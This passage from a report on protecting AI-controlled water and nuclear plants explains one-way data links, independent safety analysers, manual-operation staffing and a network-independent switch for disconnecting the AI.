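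Owners also have to decide what an alarm should trigger. The FBI recommends automating the first steps of containment, such as isolating an affected system, because AI-driven attacks move too fast for people. This is sensible for office computers, but if alarms stopped a waterworks' supply ten times a week, the interruptions would do more harm than most attacks.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

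Network separation limits the damage when a detector fails, and its strictest form is one-way data flow. A data diode can carry data in only one direction, so a plant can send readings to an outside AI system without giving an intruder there a way back in. According to Dahm and colleagues' account of the live-reactor experiment, NRC guidance sorts nuclear systems into five security levels and lets systems in the top two send data out but not receive it. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency lets no data enter its highest level. US drinking-water law appears to have no comparable rule.

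A one-way link can't carry commands in, so a model that controls equipment should run inside the plant's network, and staff should check new versions before bringing them in. They can compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file, to see whether anyone has altered the model since it was tested, but this won't reveal bad data in the original training. Plans to run several microreactors from one distant control room require a link that carries commands in. Designers could limit that link to commands that lower the power or shut down the reactor, so that the worst an intruder could do with it is stop a reactor that can cool itself.

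One-way flow doesn't stop someone from falsifying readings inside the plant. The separate chlorine analyser that guards against shared faults also helps with this, if it is wired straight to the shut-off valve and has no connection to the network the AI uses. An attacker would then have to tamper with the analyser itself, which usually means being on site. The analyser's limits should be just as hard to change remotely.

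CISA reports that the attacks on water controllers led to long periods of manual operation. This takes more people than many owners may expect. If a town has six pumping stations and an operator must spend half an hour at each every four hours, the visits take 18 hours a day, not counting travel. A system with one operator can't keep this up for long, so it needs an agreement with its neighbours for help, and staff need to practise manual operation before an attack.

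Staff must also be able to disconnect the AI quickly, with a switch that doesn't depend on the network under attack. It matters even more that conventional control then takes over smoothly, so that a false alarm does little harm. Suppose staff turned the AI off for an hour after each of the 526 alarms a year while they checked the readings. The plant would run without AI for about 6% of the year and lose some of the savings on chemicals and energy, but customers would still have water. If the owner has made the plant so dependent on the AI that it can't run for that hour without it, an attacker can stop the plant just by disabling the AI.
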